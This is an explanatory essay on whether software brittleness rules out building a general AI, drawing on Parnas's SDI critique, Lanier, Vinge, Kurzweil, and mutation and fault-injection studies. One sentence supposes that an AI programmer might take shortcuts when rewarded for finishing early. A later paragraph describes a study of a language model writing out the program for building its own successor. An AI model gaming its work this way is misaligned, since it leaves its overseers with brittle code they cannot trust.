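# Can software engineering scale to building a general AI? Brittleness, large codebases and the evidence

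## What does it mean to ask whether software engineering can scale to general AI?

Software engineering is the discipline of building programs that many people write together and that must keep working for years as their environment changes. General AI, also called AGI, is a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can do. The question is whether the methods used to build payroll systems and telephone exchanges would also work for a general AI, or whether faults in the program would make it fail first.

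Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) began *CYC*, their plan for a very large AI program, by naming two limits on all large software: it is brittle on problems its builders did not foresee, and it takes a lot of labour. Whether those limits rule out a general AI depends on what "brittle" means and on who or what writes the code.

### The parts of a program

Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer carries out. A line in a payroll program might read `pay = hours * rate`. A codebase is all the source code for one program or one organisation's software. The payroll system's codebase would include everything from the tax rules to the printing of payslips. Programmers divide a codebase into modules. Each module has a definite job, such as working out income tax, and the rest of the code can use it without relying on how it works inside. If the tax module needs a calendar program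 that other people wrote and still revise, the calendar program is one of its dependencies. A test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right answer, such as 200 dollars for ten hours at 20 dollars an hour. A bug is a mistake in the code, such as one that prints a payslip of zero for anybody who worked on 29 February.

Programmers divide code into modules because the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs and 1,000 parts form 499,500, so a codebase with a hundred times as many parts has roughly ten thousand times as many pairs that could conflict. Programmers try to keep most of those pairs from interacting by fixing in advance what data may pass between modules (the interface) and forbidding everything else.

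### What the 1968 conference wanted

The name "software engineering" became common after a NATO Science Committee conference in Garmisch, Germany, in October 1968, which more than fifty people from eleven countries attended. The official report, *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), says that the organisers chose the phrase as a provocation. It implied that software ought to rest on the kind of theoretical foundations and practical disciplines that older branches of engineering had, and in 1968 it plainly did not. One participant, Graham, compared the usual method of building software to building a whole aeroplane, pushing it off a cliff, letting it crash and starting again. Randell (1996), in *The 1968/69 NATO Software Engineering Reports*, believes that the idea for the title came from the conference's chairman, Fritz Bauer. Textbooks often say that the conference coined the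 term, but Meyer (2013), in *The origin of “software engineering”*, calls this a mistake that they copy from one another.

More recently, engineers at Google described software engineering as "programming integrated over time". By this definition, engineering goes beyond writing code to keeping it useful through years of new requirements, staff and dependencies.

Some attendees at Garmisch used the term "software crisis" for the gap between what people hoped to get from large systems and what they got. Two of them, David and Fraser, saw this gap in broken promises to users and in costs that exceeded estimates. The usual example was IBM's operating system OS/360, which David said had cost over 50 million dollars a year during its preparation and taken at least 5,000 man-years of work.

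*Dijkstra's Crisis* (Haigh, 2010) recounts the familiar story that the participants discovered they all had identical troubles and agreed that a crisis was raging. The discussions that Naur and Randell printed show much less agreement. Hastings worked with many large OS/360 installations and found their users reasonably satisfied. Buxton thought it obvious that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well. Kolence disliked the word "crisis" and said that the trouble was with large systems, not with payroll or sorting. Ross answered that a man having a heart attack takes little comfort from the health of his legs. The historian Hellige (2006) considers the organisers' description of the crisis greatly exaggerated.

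So the conference is weak evidence that software in general had failed, but better evidence that systems both large and new had. David reported that estimates for tasks similar to earlier ones were often accurate to within 10 to 30 percent. The trouble came when a manufacturer set out to do research and sold the result as routine production. Kinslow said he had never seen an engineer build a bridge of unprecedented span, out of brand new materials, for a kind of traffic never seen before, but that this was what had happened with OS/360. A general AI would be new in the same way, however many lines of code it took.

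### Three faults under one name

Brittleness is the tendency of a small change or an unexpected condition to cause a disproportionate failure. Lanier (2000) wrote in *One Half a Manifesto* that software "breaks before it bends". People use "brittleness" for at least three different faults, which have different causes and remedies. We can call them change brittleness, input brittleness and domain brittleness.

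Change brittleness means that editing working code can make something else stop working, a failure programmers call a regression. At Garmisch, d'Agapeyeff drew a large system as a pyramid standing on its point. The manufacturer's control program is at the bottom, with service routines above it, then a layer of adapting code, and a broad row of applications on top, such as everything a hospital runs. If the manufacturer issues a new control program that does not do everything the old one did, the layers above it can break. Change brittleness is worse in legacy code, which is old code still in use that few or none of its present maintainers wrote, because nobody remembers which parts depend on which.

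Good documentation helps less than one would expect. In *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, the programmer eaftan explains Google engineer Hyrum Wright's observation that once software has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its makers promised. For example, a hash table, a common way of storing data, returns items in an order that its documentation usually tells users not to rely on. If that order stays the same for years, some program will come to rely on it, and an otherwise harmless improvement that changes the order will break that program.

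Input brittleness is the tendency of unchanged code to fail when it receives input its author never imagined. One stormy night around 1990, a computer scientist was working from home over a telephone line, and the rain put stray characters into his commands. Reid (2020) quotes the story in *An empirical study of the reliability of UNIX utilities*. The incident led Miller, Fredriksen and So, in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, to feed random characters to the standard small programs of the UNIX operating system. They crashed between 25 and 33 percent of these programs on every version of UNIX they tried.

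In the 1980s, AI researchers used "brittleness" to mean domain brittleness. Their expert systems were programs that held a specialist's knowledge as rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called these programs brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually gave no sign when they had reached their limits. His example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But when told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy noted that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then.

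In that example, every MYCIN rule fired as written, so a regression test would have passed and a filter for garbled input would have let the question through. MYCIN had such a filter, which answered "unrecognized response" to any bacterium missing from its list. This made it safe with unknown organisms, but it still gave dangerous advice about cholera, which its rules only partly covered. The crash rate of UNIX utilities is therefore very weak evidence about whether a program can have common sense, and MYCIN's cholera advice is no evidence about whether a large codebase will still work after its next edit.

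The faults also relate to general AI differently. A system that fails outside its specialty is by definition not general, so domain brittleness is a failure to reach the goal. Change brittleness is an obstacle to reaching it, and could make a project fail even if its designers knew exactly what they wanted to build.

### Why lines of code measure size badly

Arguments about scale need a measure of size, and nearly everyone uses lines of code, which anyone can count in seconds for any codebase. At Garmisch, Harr presented figures from a project to control telephone exchanges by computer that show what this measure leaves out. He counted words of program, the units of memory that held the instructions, which have the same weaknesses as lines.

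| Program | Words | Man-years | Words per man-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational (handling calls) | 52,000 | 101 | 515 |
| Maintenance | 51,000 | 81 | 630 |
| Compiler (translates source code) | 38,000 | 17 | 2,230 |
| Translation data assembler | 25,000 | 11 | 2,270 |

The operational program was just over a third larger than the compiler but took about six times the labour. Harr's figures do not isolate the cause, but the operational program had to handle live telephone traffic alongside other programs, whereas a compiler reads one file and writes another.

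Improving a program can also reduce its line count, which makes progress look like a loss. Fraser described a system in which one area kept getting more complicated as programmers added special cases to make up for a poor basic design. When his team replaced a section at the core, the apparent need for all those additions vanished. Line counts are still useful for rough comparisons, such as between a program of ten thousand lines and one of ten million, but they do not measure difficulty, since a small program may contain an idea that took decades to find.

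### Where the weights come from

The best-known AI systems today are neural networks, which consist mostly of numbers called weights rather than source code. A network is a long calculation in which the computer takes input numbers, such as codes for the words of a question, and multiplies and adds them with the weights to produce numbers that stand for an answer. Programmers write the form of the calculation but not the weights, which usually start out random. A program called the training code then adjusts them using data.

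The smallest possible network has one weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by it. Suppose the data contain one example: for the input 2, the right output is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, which is too low by 4. The training code expresses the error as the square of the miss,

L = (2w − 6)²

and works out how fast the error changes as *w* changes, which is the slope 4(2w − 6). At *w* = 1 the slope is −16, and the minus sign means that a larger *w* would give a smaller error. So the code moves *w* a little way against the slope:

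new w = w − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.05, *w* goes from 1 to 1.8 and the output from 2 to 3.6. The next round brings *w* to 2.28 and the output to 4.56. After a few dozen rounds, *w* is almost exactly 3, though no programmer entered that value.

A large language model is trained in much the same way, but with billions of weights instead of one. The examples are stretches of text, and the right output is the text that comes next. Later rounds of training use other signals, such as people's ratings of answers, but they repeat the same loop of trying, measuring the error and adjusting. If the finished network gives bad medical advice, its maintainers usually can't find a line to correct, as they could with a bug in the training code. They have to change the data or the training and adjust the weights again.

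### Who writes the mind, and how much of it is code?

The claim that software is too brittle for building a general AI could be about a mind that people write by hand, a program that people write and that then learns, or a program that AI systems write.

CYC, which Lenat and colleagues announced in 1985, is the purest attempt to program a mind by hand. They wanted to cure domain brittleness by entering the knowledge that expert systems lacked, including facts as obvious as that an object cannot be in two places at once. When its specialized rules didn't cover a problem, the program was meant to use general knowledge or an analogy from a distant field. Ten years later, Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, estimated that the project had taken a person-century so far, with about a million commonsense axioms entered by hand. That is about ten thousand axioms per person per year, or forty per working day.

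The 1985 plan also mentions the two rival routes, which it calls machine learning and automatic programming. Lenat and colleagues called both attractive and elegant, but rejected them because decades of work had convinced the team that such systems could not scale up without starting from a large stock of real-world knowledge. Neural networks are now the main form of machine learning, and the nearest thing to automatic programming is a language model that writes and edits code.

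The labour required is a strong objection to writing a general AI by hand. Each piece of common sense takes a person some minutes to write, and nobody knows how many pieces there are. The objection has little force against a program that learns, because producing its weights takes computing time and data instead of typing.

Change brittleness applies fully to a neural network's training code, which is ordinary software with ordinary bugs. Whether it also applies to the weights depends on how trained networks behave, and experience with conventional software can't settle that. Domain brittleness might apply fully to networks too, since they can also fail on cases unlike their training data.

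Other objections, by contrast, apply mainly to learned systems. It is hard to check what a network has learned, because its knowledge is spread across numbers that nobody wrote and few people can interpret. This objection is serious, but it hardly applies to CYC, where a person can look up and correct each hand-entered axiom.

Whether code written by AI systems would also be brittle depends on what causes brittleness. If the cause is that human programmers are few, hurried and forgetful, an AI system that doesn't tire might avoid it. If the cause is the number of ways in which the parts of a large program can conflict, an AI system would face the same problem. It also matters whether the AI system writes out a mind rule by rule, as the CYC team did, or writes training code for a network. In the second case, the mind is still learned, and only the author of the training code has changed. People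 would also still have to write the software for the first AI system able to do either.

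## Why have people argued that software is too brittle for it?

The argument developed fully in a dispute about missile defence, fifteen years before Lanier used it against AI. In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, nicknamed "Star Wars"), looked for ways to shoot missiles down in flight with weapons on the ground and in orbit. Software would have to detect a launch, tell warheads from decoys, assign each target to a weapon and check whether the shot had hit.

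The SDI office appointed a panel of computer specialists to work out how. One of them, David Parnas, had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and had no objection to weapons research, but he resigned from the panel on 28 June 1985. The New York Times (1985) reported that he had reached his conclusions after attending the panel's first meeting and thinking about the problem.

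### Parnas on why nobody could trust the program

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays that Parnas sent with his resignation. He began by contrasting software with the products of older engineering. A beam that sags one centimetre under ten tonnes and two under twenty will sag about one and a half under fifteen. Small changes in the load cause small changes in the sag, so a few tests cover all the loads in between. But a program moves between separate states, and two neighbouring states can lead to completely different behaviour. The payroll program that prints a payslip of zero for work on 29 February may be right on the 28th and on 1 March, so tests on those two days would not reveal the fault.

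Computer chips also have separate states, yet Parnas considered design errors in them exceptional. Manufacturers build chips from many copies of small circuits and can test each one in every state. Programs lack this repetition because a programmer who needs the same steps twice can write them once and reuse them. Programs also have far more states. A program with only 300 yes-or-no variables has 2^300 possible states, about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dividing a program into modules helps because each one is small enough to analyse. But Parnas thought that the human mind could not fully grasp the conditions that arise when many modules interact. He did not expect better technology to remove this difference between programs and chips.

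Parnas explained that software works at all because programming is a craft of trial and error. Programmers think through the steps in the order the computer will carry them out, but they lose track as the branches and loops pile up, so they test the program and repair it. Companies release a program when the rate of new errors is low enough for management to accept, and users find many of the rest. As examples, Parnas mentioned programmers who flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

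A missile defence would get none of this help. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for, and that war would be over too quickly for anyone to repair the program. The enemy would choose the decoys and try to destroy part of the computer network, so the programmers could not know what the inputs would look like or which machines would still be running. The program would also have to combine the software of many sensors and weapons, whose makers would each keep changing their own part. By every cost estimate Parnas had seen, it would be the largest software project anyone had attempted.

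Parnas had tried the better methods himself. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild an existing real-time program with the techniques that academics recommended, such as precise specifications and a strict division into modules. They expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. The techniques reduced errors without eliminating them, and they worked best for people who had already built something similar. For example, his team found it unexpectedly hard to design an interface that would hide the mathematical model of the earth's shape from the rest of the program, because nobody had designed one before. He wrote that he could not build the missile-defence system even if he were given the job and all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect twenty years of research to change that.

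### Why he thought AI and proofs would not help

Supporters of SDI hoped AI would help. Parnas answered that people used the term in two ways. Some meant any program that solves a problem that used to require human intelligence. He had seen outstanding programs of this kind, but each was specific to its problem, and he could find no common technique to borrow. Others meant rule-based programming, the method behind expert systems like MYCIN. He called this method dangerous because its practitioners add a new rule whenever they find a case the old rules miss, until nobody can predict what the program will do. The success everybody cited was a program that chose parts for VAX computers, but Parnas had read a paper describing it as a maintenance nightmare. Rule-based programming also needs an expert to imitate, and he doubted that any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

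Automatic programming did not impress him either. In the 1940s the term meant a program that punched the right holes in a paper tape, and later, translating languages such as FORTRAN into machine code. Each time, a person still had to specify exactly what the computer should do, in a somewhat more convenient language, and people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs.

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification. The proofs Parnas had seen covered only programs of well under 500 lines that did neat mathematical tasks. Proofs of larger programs would not have saved the project either, because a proof can only establish that a program matches its specification, and nobody knew enough about the coming battle to write an adequate specification.

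The point about specifications applies well to general AI, because nobody can write down in advance what would count as a correct response to everything a person might ask. The point about testing is much weaker here, since developers can try an AI system on millions of tasks, watch it fail and repair it. Parnas credited this kind of trial and error with making ordinary software usable. Developers would lose that advantage only if the first serious failure were one they could not undo. His case is therefore much stronger against a missile shield than against a general AI.

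### The reply from the rest of the panel

The remaining members published their conclusions in December 1985 as the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*. They agreed with Parnas on many points. They expected every program of useful complexity to contain errors, and they expected no breakthrough that would let anyone write ten million lines without a mistake. They did not think that AI, automatic programming or verification would be enough on its own, and they accepted that only a war could test the whole system. Even so, they judged the software feasible with technology that could exist within several years.

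Their reason was that the contractors had set the programmers the wrong task. An earlier official study had sketched an idealised system in which every sensor and weapon shared one record of all the objects in the sky. The contractors followed the sketch closely, designing the sensors and weapons first and relying on software to connect them. The Eastport Study Group wanted to choose hardware that needed less software. Satellites would form battle groups and act mostly on local information. The panel estimated that tight coordination between groups, which would stop two weapons from firing at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 percent. Without that coordination, the designers could write a simpler program and test its parts separately.

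The panel compared this with the nuclear missiles that the United States already had. Nobody had tested a full launch of those either, but one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If a missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect about 800 hits from 1,000 missiles.

That multiplication is only valid if the failures are independent, and copies of a program are much less independent than missiles. If a certain kind of decoy triggers a bug in one satellite, it will trigger the same bug in every satellite that runs the same code. The panel proposed having several teams write different programs for the same job. It also recommended research into whether separate teams tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes would make the technique much less useful.

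Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, repeated his main objection, that nobody could check the software by using it. Cohen and Seitz (1986), in *Star Wars Software*, replied for the panel that Parnas and another critic, Lin, were addressing their own concerns rather than the Eastport report. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft filed under John McCarthy's initials, objects more bluntly that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex program. That is true, but Parnas had claimed that nobody had a method for doing this or was about to have one, not that such a law existed.

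Congress asked for another opinion, and the Office of Technology Assessment produced *SDI* (1988) after two years' work. *The World* (1988), a column of news briefs in the Los Angeles Times, reported its warning that the software might fail the first and only time anyone used it. *Catastrophic Failure*, a commentary in the same newspaper, described the chance of this as very good. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the criticism incorrect in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*. The United States never built the shield that Reagan had described, so neither view was tested.

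The useful idea for general AI in the Eastport reply is that people can sometimes redesign a task to need less coordination. A missile shield redesigned this way would lose about a fifth of its performance. Nobody has a comparable figure for a mind, and the loss might be much greater. For example, the distant analogies planned for CYC would only work if knowledge from one part of the program could reach any other part.

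### Lanier's chain of reasons

Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, disagreed with colleagues who expected computers to overtake people by about 2020. They relied on Moore's law, which he described as computing speed for a given cost doubling about every year and a half. Lanier objected that somebody would have to write the software that started the process, and that people had given no evidence that they could.

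He blamed the trouble on brittleness, complaining that software that "breaks before it bends" must be perfect in a universe that "prefers statistics". The Eastport panel had already suggested a partial solution, which was for a program that reports 600 launches to report its uncertainty as well. An estimate of 600 give or take 4 would justify activating the defence. If the estimate were 600 give or take 400, the rest of the system could infer that some sensor was probably wrong.

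Lanier also argued that the larger a program gets, the more of it is likely to be legacy code. Its pieces were written at different times for different purposes, so programmers spend more and more effort on small incompatibilities between them. They could make the program easier for later programmers to work on, but planning ahead takes time and money, so each programmer tends to choose a shortcut that makes the program more brittle. Faster chips add to the time pressure, because companies rush out new versions to take advantage of them. Lanier thought that many of these failings might appear even if something other than a human wrote the code. If he is right, even an AI programmer that never tires might take shortcuts when its employer rewards finishing early.

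He argued that faster hardware would not solve these problems, because they grow along with the processors. His example was a program that built a searchable index of the files on his laptop. Around 1990 it took about an hour, but in 2000, on a far faster laptop, it had to run overnight, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of reading from disk. Many calculations also take much more than twice as long when the data double. The example is good evidence that faster chips do not automatically produce better software. But the program was only slow and still worked, so the example doesn't show how often large programs break.

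In the last step of the argument, Lanier responded to some of his colleagues, who hoped to run a neural network on an ordinary operating system and wait for hardware to improve until the network became clever enough to rewrite the operating system beneath it. He said that in every example he knew, a layer that can change fast cannot change very much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. Programmers could write a new applet (a small program inside a web page) quickly, but it would look much like every other quickly written applet.

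This step in the argument has held up least well. Training can turn a network of random weights into a system that writes essays and computer programs, so the fast layer can change a great deal while the slow layer beneath it, the operating system, stays the same. A weaker form of Lanier's point still holds, because a fault in the slow layer can stop everything above it.

He left open whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or whether the difficulty is intrinsic to software. He thought no question mattered more for the future of mankind, if his colleagues' forecasts had any credibility. For the view that the difficulty is intrinsic, he offered only what he called metaphorical support. He wrote that evolution also seems to have a software crisis, in that it has always been slow, perhaps because finding a workable variation of something so complex takes a long time. The comparison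 does little to support that view, because evolution did eventually produce human intelligence, and without a programmer who understood the design.

### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge is best known for the idea of a technological Singularity, the point at which people create, or become, creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. On 15 February 2007 he gave a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), in which he imagined that nobody ever works out how to "do the software". He called the resulting period the Age of Failed Dreams, though he still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

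He listed symptoms that might identify such an age. Software engineers would still produce software much as before. Projects meant to exploit more powerful hardware would fail more and more spectacularly, some so badly that no amount of money could hide the failure and their owners would have to abandon them. Fully automatic systems would have new kinds of disaster. Human air traffic controllers occasionally direct one aircraft into another, but a bug in an automatic system could send a dozen to the same point at once.

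In Vinge's scenario, the trouble would then spread to hardware. Customers who could not use faster chips properly would stop paying for them, and manufacturers would improve chips more slowly, even where physics allowed further gains. As a result, research into materials for new chips would stagnate. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage would keep improving longest. The world would have excellent audio-visual entertainment and enormous databases that no software could properly exploit, and by then few people would be surprised that human-level AI had not arrived. Vinge imagined elderly nerds in retirement homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

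Most of this story is about what would happen if the brittleness argument were right, and it adds little support for the argument itself. It is useful because it describes symptoms that people can look for. The link from software to hardware is also weaker than it looks. Demand for faster chips depends on people finding any good use for them, and that use need not involve much new hand-written code. For example, the same training code can use more computing to produce better neural network weights.

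### The argument in four lines

Put together, these writings suggest an argument that none of the three men set out in quite this form:

1. A general AI needs a far larger program than anyone has yet built.
2. The cost of failures and changes rises faster than the size of the program.
3. No known method stops that rise.
4. So present methods will not produce a general AI.

Parnas was writing about missile defence, so he did not argue for the premise about size, and Lanier and Vinge mostly took it for granted. The relevant evidence is how much code people have to write for different kinds of AI. CYC fits the premise, but a neural network fits it much less well, because nobody has to write the weights. The human genome is also relevant, because it gives a rough limit on how long a description of a brain's initial design has to be.

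Bug counts and labour figures for programs of different sizes are relevant to the premise about rising costs, as are the records of large and small projects. These comparisons have to allow for the kind of program, because size explained only part of the cost in Harr's telephone project.

How steeply the cost rises matters as much as whether it rises. Suppose a general AI needs a program a hundred times larger than the largest one people can now afford. If cost grew in proportion to size, the larger program would cost 100 times as much. If cost grew as size to the power 1.2, it would cost about 250 times as much. If cost grew as the square of size, as the number of possible conflicts between parts does, it would cost 10,000 times as much. The premise as worded covers the last two cases but not the first, and while a government might conceivably pay 250 times as much, it could never pay 10,000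 times as much.

The best evidence on methods that might stop the rise comes from codebases that have kept growing for decades. If their maintainers can still change them with manageable effort, something they do must be holding the rise back. Also relevant are the size of the programs that people can now formally verify, compared with the limit of 500 lines in 1985, and the performance of AI systems on old code they did not write. The conclusion applies only to present methods and could stop being true as they change, and Parnas limited his own prediction to twenty years.

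### Kurzweil's figures

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the people Lanier was arguing against, replied in his 2001 Edge essay *One Half an Argument* that complex software doesn't have to be brittle. He said that programs that land aircraft or monitor patients in critical care run with very few breakdowns, if any. He said he knew of no crash caused by automatic landing software, while human pilots had certainly caused some.

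These examples refute the claim that complex software always fails. They are weaker evidence against Lanier's claim, which Kurzweil himself quoted, that nobody can make complex software both reliable and easy to modify. Aircraft software, for example, is reliable but hard to modify. According to Parnas, even a minor change to a military aircraft's software required extensive tests on the ground and then in the air.

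Kurzweil's other evidence was the progress in speech recognition software. He wrote that in 1985, a 5,000-dollar program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001, a 50-dollar program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes. Customers gained a lot, but the comparison is a poor measure of how easy the program was to write, because the price of a copy also depends on how many copies the company sells, and the later program ran on much faster computers.

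He also gave two figures for the productivity of programmers, which roughly agree. He estimated that it doubled about every six years, which over 25 years is a gain of 2^(25/6), or about 18 times. He also said that his teams of three or four people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people a year or more 25 years earlier. Twelve people for twelve months is 144 person-months, and four people for three months is 12, so the gain is about 12 times, or a doubling every seven years. Since he said "a dozen or more" and "a year or more", the real gain could easily have been 18 times.

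They are still one man's recollection of his own projects, and they support part of Lanier's complaint. Kurzweil said the price-performance of processors doubled about every year, which would make it about 33 million times better over the same 25 years. The example also involves small teams, while the brittleness argument is about programs far too large for four people to write.

If the same rate held for very large programs, productivity could eventually catch up even if costs kept rising faster than size. At one doubling every six years, programmers would close a 250-fold gap in about 48 years and a 10,000-fold gap in about 80. Brittleness would then delay a hand-written general AI by decades but not rule it out. Kurzweil expected a shorter wait because he thought developers could learn the brain's methods and use self-organising programs, such as neural networks, instead of hand-written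 rules.

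## How brittle is code when it is measured?

The brittleness argument relies on a claim that experimenters can test, which is that small faults in a program usually cause large failures. Parnas's contrast between beams and programs suggests why they might. The text of a program can't be slightly off in the way a beam can, because each character is either the right one or a different one, and the computer carries out whatever it finds. These three lines pay people half as much again for every hour over 40:

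```
pay = hours * rate
if hours > 40:
    pay = pay + (hours - 40) * rate / 2
```

Someone who works 50 hours at 20 dollars an hour should get 1,100 dollars. Here are five mistakes, each of a single character:

- With `<` in place of `>`, that person gets 1,000 dollars, and somebody who worked 30 hours gets 500 instead of 600.
- If the last line has 4 instead of 40, the 50-hour week pays 1,460 dollars.
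- If the last line has `rat` instead of `rate`, the program stops with an error.
- With `41` in the second line, the only people who lose money are those who worked more than 40 hours and no more than 41. Tests on 30 and 50 hours would both pass.
- With `>=` in place of `>`, nobody's pay ever changes, because at exactly 40 hours the extra pay is zero.

One wrong character can change a program's behavior completely, not at all, or in a way that nobody notices for years. How often each happens is an empirical question.

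Very short programs are one extreme, because every character in them counts. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that writes out the program for building its own successor. Of the 60 copies of the program it produced over three generations, 43 were exact and 17 contained random copying errors, all of them fatal. In one, the file name `offspring.model` became `ox.tering.model`, so the new model was saved where nothing would look for it. The researchers then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores. An error that changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment did no harm, and all 20 of the next generation inherited it.

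### What the simplest arithmetic predicts

Suppose a program has 10,000 parts, each works with probability 0.9999, and the program fails if any part fails. The chance that it works is

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

With 100,000 parts of the same quality, it would work about once in 22,000 attempts. If this were a fair model of software, large programs would almost never run.

The model assumes that every part is necessary on every run, that no part has a retry or a backup, that parts fail independently, and that a wrong result in one part always ruins the final result. Real systems break all of these assumptions. Many, for example, retry parts that fail. If a part fails one time in 10,000 because of a temporary problem such as a lost network message, a retry reduces the chance of failure to one in 100 million, and all 10,000 parts then work on 99.99 percent of runs. A spare copy of each part has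 the same effect if the copies fail independently.

Trying again or running a spare copy does little against bugs, because the second attempt or the copy runs into the same bug. Having separate teams write different versions, as the Eastport panel suggested, also helps less than one might hope. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) cites Knight and Leveson's classic experiment, which found that the teams' errors were correlated.

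That leaves masking, where a part goes wrong but the final result is still right. If two thirds of part failures were masked, the chance of a right result would rise from 37 percent to about 72 percent, and if 99 percent were masked, it would rise to 99 percent. Researchers have measured masking by damaging programs on purpose.

### Random edits

Schulte and colleagues made random edits to 22 programs totalling over 150,000 lines of code. Fourteen were ordinary software such as the web server lighttpd, four came from a collection made for testing research, and four were small sorting programs. The researchers copied, deleted or swapped randomly chosen statements in the source code, or did the same to the machine-level instructions that a compiler produces. They made at least 200 variants of each program for each kind of edit at each level, more than 26,000 in total. They edited only code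 that the tests ran, because edits to unused code would always pass.

On average, 36.8 percent of the variants still passed every test. (The similarity to the 37 percent above is a coincidence.) The lowest figure for any program was 21.2 percent. This is partly because many different programs can usually do the same job correctly. For example, one common sorting method splits a list in two and sorts each part, and swapping the two lines that sort the parts doesn't change the sorted list.

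Some edits counted as harmless may have broken the programs in ways the tests were too weak to detect. The tests for the image converter ImageMagick, for example, ran less than one percent of its statements. To address this, Schulte and colleagues compared programs with good and bad tests. The share of harmless edits was 26.7 percent for the sorting programs, whose ten tests covered every instruction, 29.8 percent for the research collection, which had thousands of tests per program, and 43.7 percent for the ordinary software. They considered these figures fairly close. But the share is highest where the tests are weakest, as it would be if weak tests were missing damage, so something over a quarter is a safer estimate than 37 percent. The researchers also read 35 surviving variants of one sorting program by hand and found that all of them still sorted correctly, with twelve differing only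 in the spaces they printed.

Another of their experiments shows that programs can pass the same tests and still behave differently. They planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and made 5,000 variants of each program that passed all the existing tests. In eight programs, at least one variant happened to repair a planted bug, which they detected with a test they had held back. Harmful changes could have passed the existing tests in the same way.

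Most random edits did break the program. If each edit independently had a 36.8 percent chance of being harmless, a program would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten. Yet Schulte and colleagues accumulated 250 edits in a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions without breaking it, by testing after every edit and discarding the variants that failed. A programmer who runs the tests after each edit has the same protection.

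None of this measures how hard it is to make a change that somebody wants. A random edit counts as a success if the program's results don't change. A programmer who adds a new tax rule needs one result to change and all the others to stay the same, which is harder.

### Wrong values in a running program

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in a lecture that changing a single bit of a program could have the most drastic consequences. Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Attraction*, tested this idea on ten Java programs of 42 to 568 lines. In each run, they left the code alone and changed one value once, either by adding 1 to a whole number or by switching a value between true and false. They did this at every possible place and moment for a fixed set of inputs, which took 2,917,701 runs. The output was still completely correct in 67.76 percent of them.

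This experiment largely avoids the problem of weak tests, because the researchers chose programs whose output they could check in full. For example, they could decrypt an encrypted message and compare it with the original. The averages hide large differences, though:

| Program | Still correct after adding 1 | Still correct after flipping true/false |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges in an image | 94% | 72% |
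| Finding roots of a polynomial | 90% | 84% |
| Sorting | 77% | 47% |
| Compressing text | 76% | 0.8% |
| Fitting a line to data | 47% | 0.04% |
| MD5 (computing a fingerprint of a text) | 29% | 1% |

The researchers then looked at why programs could tolerate these errors. The edge finder averages the brightness of neighbouring pixels, so one slightly wrong pixel has little effect. The root finder repeats its calculation until the answer is good enough, so an error usually just makes it take longer. The sorting program picks one item to divide the list around, and any item works. In several programs, adding 1 only reserved more memory than necessary. Subtracting 1 in the same place could make a program fail every time, as it did in a Sudoku solver whose board became one row too small.

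Some of the tolerance came from the choice of inputs. One part of MD5 seemed able to skip most of its steps safely, but only because the test texts were 100 characters long. When Danglot and colleagues tried a 10,000-character text, the result was wrong. They accept that their figures may be too high for this reason.

A more important limit is that they disturbed each run only once, whereas a bug is there every time the computer reaches the faulty line. The root finder can recover from one wrong number, but it might never finish if the same number were wrong in every round. So the 68 percent figure is better evidence about temporary errors than about programming mistakes.

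### Why errors fade on the way out

Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, gives a more general reason for masking, which is that calculation destroys information. Adding 3 and 5 gives 8, but so does adding 2 and 6, so the sum doesn't show which pair went in. If one error turns the 3 into a 2 and another turns the 5 into a 6, the sum is still 8 and neither error shows. Multiplying by zero removes any error in the other number. The more steps there are between an error and the output, the more chances the error has to disappear.

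Langdon tested ten programs that produce the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The largest had 131,159 operations. He replaced intermediate results with random numbers 9,743,720 times, and the output stayed the same in 99.7 percent of cases. Each level of nesting stopped between 18 and 28 percent of the errors that reached it, so only one in a hundred was left after 14 to 23 levels. Adding 1 to an intermediate result had almost the same effect as replacing it with a random number, because multiplying by zero removes an error of any size.

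The 99.7 percent figure is weak evidence about ordinary software, because a computer bred these programs. Over 1,000 generations, it recombined earlier programs and kept the better ones, with no limit on length. A person can write a Fibonacci program in a few lines, so most of those 131,159 operations must have been padding. In the smallest of the ten programs, with 771 operations, 7.5 percent of the places mattered, compared with 0.1 percent in the largest.

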